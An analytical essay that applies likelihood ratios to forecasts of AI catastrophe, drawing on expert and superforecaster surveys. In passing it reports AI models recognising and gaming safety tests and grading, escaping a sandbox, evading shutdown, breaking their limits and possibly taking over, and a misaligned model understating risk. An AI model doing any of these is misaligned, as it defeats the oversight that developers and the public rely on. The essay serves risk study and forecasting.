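- Aftermath: humanity will probably get through the arrival of superintelligence, and the greater danger is losing its safety or its freedom later.

The best-known argument that AI will bring change slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that after a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to be cautious with AI for good reasons. They would rather make society resilient to shocks than restrict who may build AI.

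People who agree about what decides survival can still disagree about the odds. Yudkowsky and Garriga-Alonso both treat the technical problem as decisive, but Yudkowsky expects researchers to fail and Garriga-Alonso thinks today's methods will be enough. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, which places him with the coordination hypothesis. Greenblatt belongs there too, because he thinks the risk depends on how hard people try. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply much of the case for preparing for the aftermath, and Kulveit and colleagues add the danger that people gradually lose their influence.

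*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect to happen. Under the "replacement doctrine", which is close to slow change, AI takes over much of people's work without ending civilisation or giving anyone overwhelming power. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", nobody can control superintelligence. People who hold the last two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it. Evidence of fast progress therefore counts against the replacement doctrine but doesn't help anyone choose between the other two.

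### How far one observation should move an opinion

A supporter of any of the four hypotheses can explain almost any event afterwards. It is more useful to ask beforehand how probable the event would be if each hypothesis were true. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is then

odds after = odds before × P(observation | first hypothesis) / P(observation | second hypothesis).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. An observation with a ratio near 1 should change nobody's mind, however dramatic it looks.

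Suppose a new model behaves well throughout its safety evaluations. The probability of this might be 0.9 if alignment is easy, and 0.7 if alignment is hard but models recognise tests. Good behaviour is then about 1.3 times as likely if alignment is easy, so someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that alignment is easy should raise that estimate to 56 per cent. Ten good results would be about 12 times as likely if alignment is easy, provided they were independent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so later results add much less than the first. Bad behaviour is more informative because it is three times as likely if alignment is hard (0.3 against 0.1). A single bad result would lower the same person's estimate from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

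Suppose a developer halts a profitable release because of safety evidence. The probability of this might be 0.3 if the institutions that govern AI are adequate and 0.05 if they aren't. A halt is then six times as likely if the institutions are adequate, so someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that they are should move to 86 per cent. If no developer halts a release, the same person should drop only to 42 per cent.

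Before anyone knows the results, however, the two tests are about equally useful. The evaluation will move this person's opinion by 10 percentage points on average, and waiting to see whether a developer halts will move it by 12.5. A halt would be stronger evidence, but the chance of one is less than one in five.

The ratio also depends on exactly what counts as the event. A delay of two months, like Anthropic's with its Mythos class of models, is fairly likely even if institutions are poor. If its probability is 0.5 with adequate institutions and 0.25 without them, the ratio is only 2. People who want to learn from such events have to write down their definitions and probabilities in advance, or they will choose whichever reading suits them.

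### What would change the minds of sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to do this together (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The participants were 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

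Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each held regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change the participants' estimates of the danger. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour each for four questions.

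The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Even the concerned group's small shift owed little to the debate. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three credited the way governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive.

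That last change affected the result because the study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so permanent rule by a gentle AI would not count. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, which also separates the slow change hypothesis from the other three.

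The table shows seven of the questions that mattered most to one group or the other. Each column gives a group's median, so a row doesn't describe any single person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
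| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters think it over 90% likely that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
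| AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That question is less useful to anyone else because it doesn't specify what evidence the researchers or superforecasters would have seen. The sceptics would not change their view at all if alignment researchers became less worried. They wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

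The question about copying and evading shutdown was the best at reducing disagreement between the two sides, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical pair. Most of that reduction would come from a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned participant. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap between the pair's estimates would widen from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's.

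Some popular topics were useless as evidence. Faster growth in the US economy, a legal requirement to test AI before deployment, and AI that writes scientific reviews and best-selling apps had no effect on the view of the median member of either group.

These movements are small partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore have at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent. The questions also covered only seven of the 77 years to 2100.

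Most of the questions in the table remain open because they run until 2030. One less influential question, whether AI would solve new problems in mathematics, looks settled, since AI has now proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. The concerned group had put the chance of success at 10 per cent and the sceptics at 20 per cent. By the participants' own figures, this result should barely change their estimates of the risk to survival. The concerned group's median risk would be 20 per cent with such a success and about 24 per cent without one, and the sceptics' would be 0.12 per cent with one and 0.10 per cent without.

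Two of the study's other questions remain open, although events have been relevant to both. One is whether AI could evade shutdown. The July 2026 incident did not show that it could, because the UK institute stopped every run. The other is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive system after it sought power. OpenAI paused work after the sandbox escape that September, but pausing work is different from destroying a system, and the escape may not have been an attempt to gain power.

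### What the newer panels add

The institute now runs a larger continuing survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. The most relevant results come from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert estimate of the chance of a catastrophe involving AI, depending on how AI develops up to 2030.

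| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts think fast progress makes a catastrophe this century about five times as likely. Forecasters on both sides gave the same reason, that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This supports the coordination hypothesis over slow change, but it is only opinion, since nobody has seen a world with such rapid progress.

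The panel's experts put the risk at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050 when no speed of AI progress was specified, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Weighting the rapid scenario at one quarter and the slow one at three quarters gives about the same figures, though this is only a rough guide because medians don't combine so neatly. It suggests that the experts' estimates were low in large part because they expected AI to improve slowly. The higher row is therefore more relevant to a reader who now considers rapid progress likely.

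Some of the apparent disagreement between the experts' 2 per cent and Dario Amodei's 25 per cent is about which events to include. The institute describes Amodei's figure as a chance of human extinction, but Transformer quotes him as talking about things going "really, really badly". A permanent dictatorship that killed no one might fit his words, but the panel would not count it as a catastrophe.

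The panel's dates have quickly become outdated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they would agree, the median date was 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all their desk work, for no more than five times the cost. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

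The wording about what panellists will agree on needs care, because a forecast of what experts will say is different from a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report for this reason. In the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter credits titotal with explaining the error.

### What kind of disagreement this is

If people disagreed about AI because they had different values, no observation could settle the matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) checked whether values were the cause. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk into premises, across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two human reviewers had no objections to 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

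The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where the arguments diverged. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
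| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is desirable | 17% | 11% |

The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. Evidence could help answer both questions. By contrast, when guests argued about AI companions, some disagreed about what a genuine relationship is, which no experiment can decide.

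The guests of one podcast may not be typical, and the arguments people give in public may not be why they hold their opinions. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found that predictions and beliefs about how AI works mattered more than moral conflict. The two groups in their study started from different comparisons, which a podcast transcript might not reveal. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species. People with different starting points can read the same event differently, so it helps to test specific predictions that both sides made beforehand.

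### Whose forecasts deserve weight

One set of such predictions comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. On three other tests of AI ability, experts also gave what happened two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

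Faster progress in language models could explain all four results, so they aren't independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If that faster progress explains them completely, the ratio is only that for the Olympiad, about 4 to 1, which is still a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that trends would continue.

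Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already 100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but it had scored 94 per cent by September.

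The revenue figure is stronger evidence against slow change than the mathematics is, because it measures how much people pay to use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be the slow part. It doesn't refute them, since programmers can adopt a new tool in a week and hospitals can't. But anyone estimating the speed of progress should rely more on AI experts and company leaders than on superforecasters, and should probably move even the experts' dates earlier.

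Accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress are weak evidence that a forecaster can judge whether fast AI would be fatal. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk. The scores covered many subjects besides AI and differed little between the two groups, so a weak connection could have gone undetected. Company leaders who were right about sales deserve no extra trust about safety as a result, particularly as they profit from reassuring customers. Nobody has a long enough track record on alignment or government behaviour to settle whose estimates are more reliable.

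AI itself may become a useful forecaster. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. This casts doubt on another claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at such forecasts. Since September the institute has published catastrophe forecasts from a group of leading models. But likelihood ratios require conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a halted release if institutions were adequate, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the skills still to be tested. A misaligned model would also have a reason to understate the danger from AI, so its forecasts would need to be checked against those of people and unrelated models.

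### Christiano's three years and Erdil's fourteen

Informed opinion still varied widely in late 2026. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers in the 2023 question about halved estimates, and he doesn't sound as if his worry has halved.

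The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that a burst of self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts may be closer than they seem. If a takeover would require such a burst, and half of all bursts would lead to a takeover, Erdil's figures imply a 10 per cent chance of takeover before 2029. Christiano might well call that high. Even a 20 per cent chance of AI that surpasses every expert within about two years makes preparation urgent.

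Suppose someone on the faster side gives the burst a 60 per cent chance before 2029. If it doesn't happen, that favours Erdil by 0.8/0.4, or 2 to 1. If it does, that favours the faster view by 3 to 1, but by then there may be little time left to use the information. Studying Christiano's mechanism would give better evidence, and people can do that now. If models keep gaming their grading in situations they don't recognise as tests, despite serious efforts to stop them, his concern becomes more credible whatever the date.

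### Reading an accident

A serious accident would provide evidence through both its cause and the response to it. If investigators found that the developer had skipped a known precaution, that would suggest haste and so support the coordination hypothesis, whereas an accident that happened even though the developer had done everything experts recommended would support the skill hypothesis. The July 2026 incident had elements of both. The lack of monitoring was careless, but nobody yet fully knows how to stop a model from knowingly breaking its limits.

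The response to the accident would show whether institutions can learn from smaller disasters, as Carlsmith hoped they would. A voluntary promise in the following weeks would be weak evidence, because it is almost equally likely whether or not they can learn. Binding rules would be much better evidence if they still apply after the next election and cover more than the fault that caused the accident.

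Forecasters don't agree on whether AI accidents should make people more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median risk estimate after such events was 37 per cent. In the hour-long forecasts it was 17 per cent, lower than the group's estimate if the events didn't happen. The group had only 11 people, so the difference may be due to chance. But forecasters have good reason to be unsure, because an accident would show that AI is dangerous and also make a strong response more likely.

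Humanity may not get this evidence in time. The expert panel gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage. If such an event did happen by then, the panel thought it was equally likely to come before or after 2035. This implies only about a 31 per cent chance of such a warning by 2035.

### What to watch for

The table lists observations that bear on each condition. Each hypothesis except slow change is that one condition is the main obstacle to survival, so good news about that condition counts against the hypothesis. A ratio of 6 against coordination means the observation is six times as probable if coordination is not the main obstacle as if it is. The ratios are rough judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

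| Condition | What is seen | Counts for or against | Ratio | When it could be known | What could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | AI does more and more of the research, but progress gets no faster | For slow change | 3 | By 2028 | Companies keep their best models private |
| Speed of change | AI runs several large organisations for a year with little human help | Against slow change | 5 | 2027–2030 | Hidden human labour |
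| Technical safety | Models behave well in ordinary safety tests | Against skill | 1.3 | Now | Models recognise the tests |
| Technical safety | Auditors find nearly all planted faults without hints, in several generations of models | Against skill | 5 | 2028–2030 | Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones |
| Technical safety | A model does serious harm although its developer took every known precaution | For skill | 4 | After an accident | The developer conceals a shortcut |
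| Developers able to stop | A developer halts a profitable release on safety evidence, with no public incident | Against coordination | 6 | Any time | The product was unfinished or computing power was short |
| International coordination | A major government blocks a release on safety grounds | Against coordination | 1.5 | Even odds by 2030, according to the expert panel | The real motive is trade or military advantage |
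| International coordination | American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's data centres | Against coordination | 8 | 2027–2030 | Secret sites elsewhere |
| Response to accidents | Broad, binding rules take effect within a year and survive an election | Against coordination | 4 | A few years after an accident | Nobody enforces the rules |
| Stability afterwards | Voters replace an AI system that runs a major public service | Against aftermath | 2 | 2030s | The replacement is nearly the same system |
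| Stability afterwards | Several large democracies become authoritarian as their governments automate | For aftermath | 3 | By 2040 | They would have done so without AI |

The low ratio for a blocked release reflects a US government order of 12 June 2026, which, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was an export control on models already released. It shows that a government can act quickly against a leading developer, but a government that only wanted an advantage over its rivals might have done the same.

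The democracy row has a forecast to compare with events. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the ten largest economies, besides China and Russia, will be authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about speed, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. Two more becoming authoritarian would be weak evidence unless the countries that automated most also lost the most freedom.

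Multiplying the likelihood ratios together can overstate the evidence if the signs share a cause. Inspections, a halted release and good rules after an accident could all follow from one period of friendly relations between the United States and China. Together they would then be little stronger as evidence than the strongest of them alone.

### What only the outcome would settle

Tests can only simulate an opportunity to take over, so the critical try would give the first direct evidence of what a system does with a real one. Surviving it would still leave considerable doubt about whether the developer's methods work. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent if they work and 50 per cent if they don't. Survival would then favour the view that they work by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2 to 1. Someone who gave them an even chance beforehand should still see a 34 per cent chance that they don't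 work and humanity was lucky. A takeover would be 50 to 1 evidence that the methods don't work, but by then nobody could correct them.

A treaty has a similar problem. Years without a discovered violation could mean that everyone complied or that a secret project went undetected, and the project's success might be the first proof that it existed. Researchers also cannot rule out an undiscovered technology that would let a small group destroy civilisation. They can strengthen defences against weapons they can imagine, but the vulnerable world hypothesis also covers those that nobody has thought of.

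Evidence that the danger has passed would take the longest to gather. People would have to observe about 174,000 years without a catastrophe to establish from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly hazard meets the perfection barrier's standard of about 1 in 58,000. A century without a catastrophe would rule out only hazards above about 3 per cent a year.
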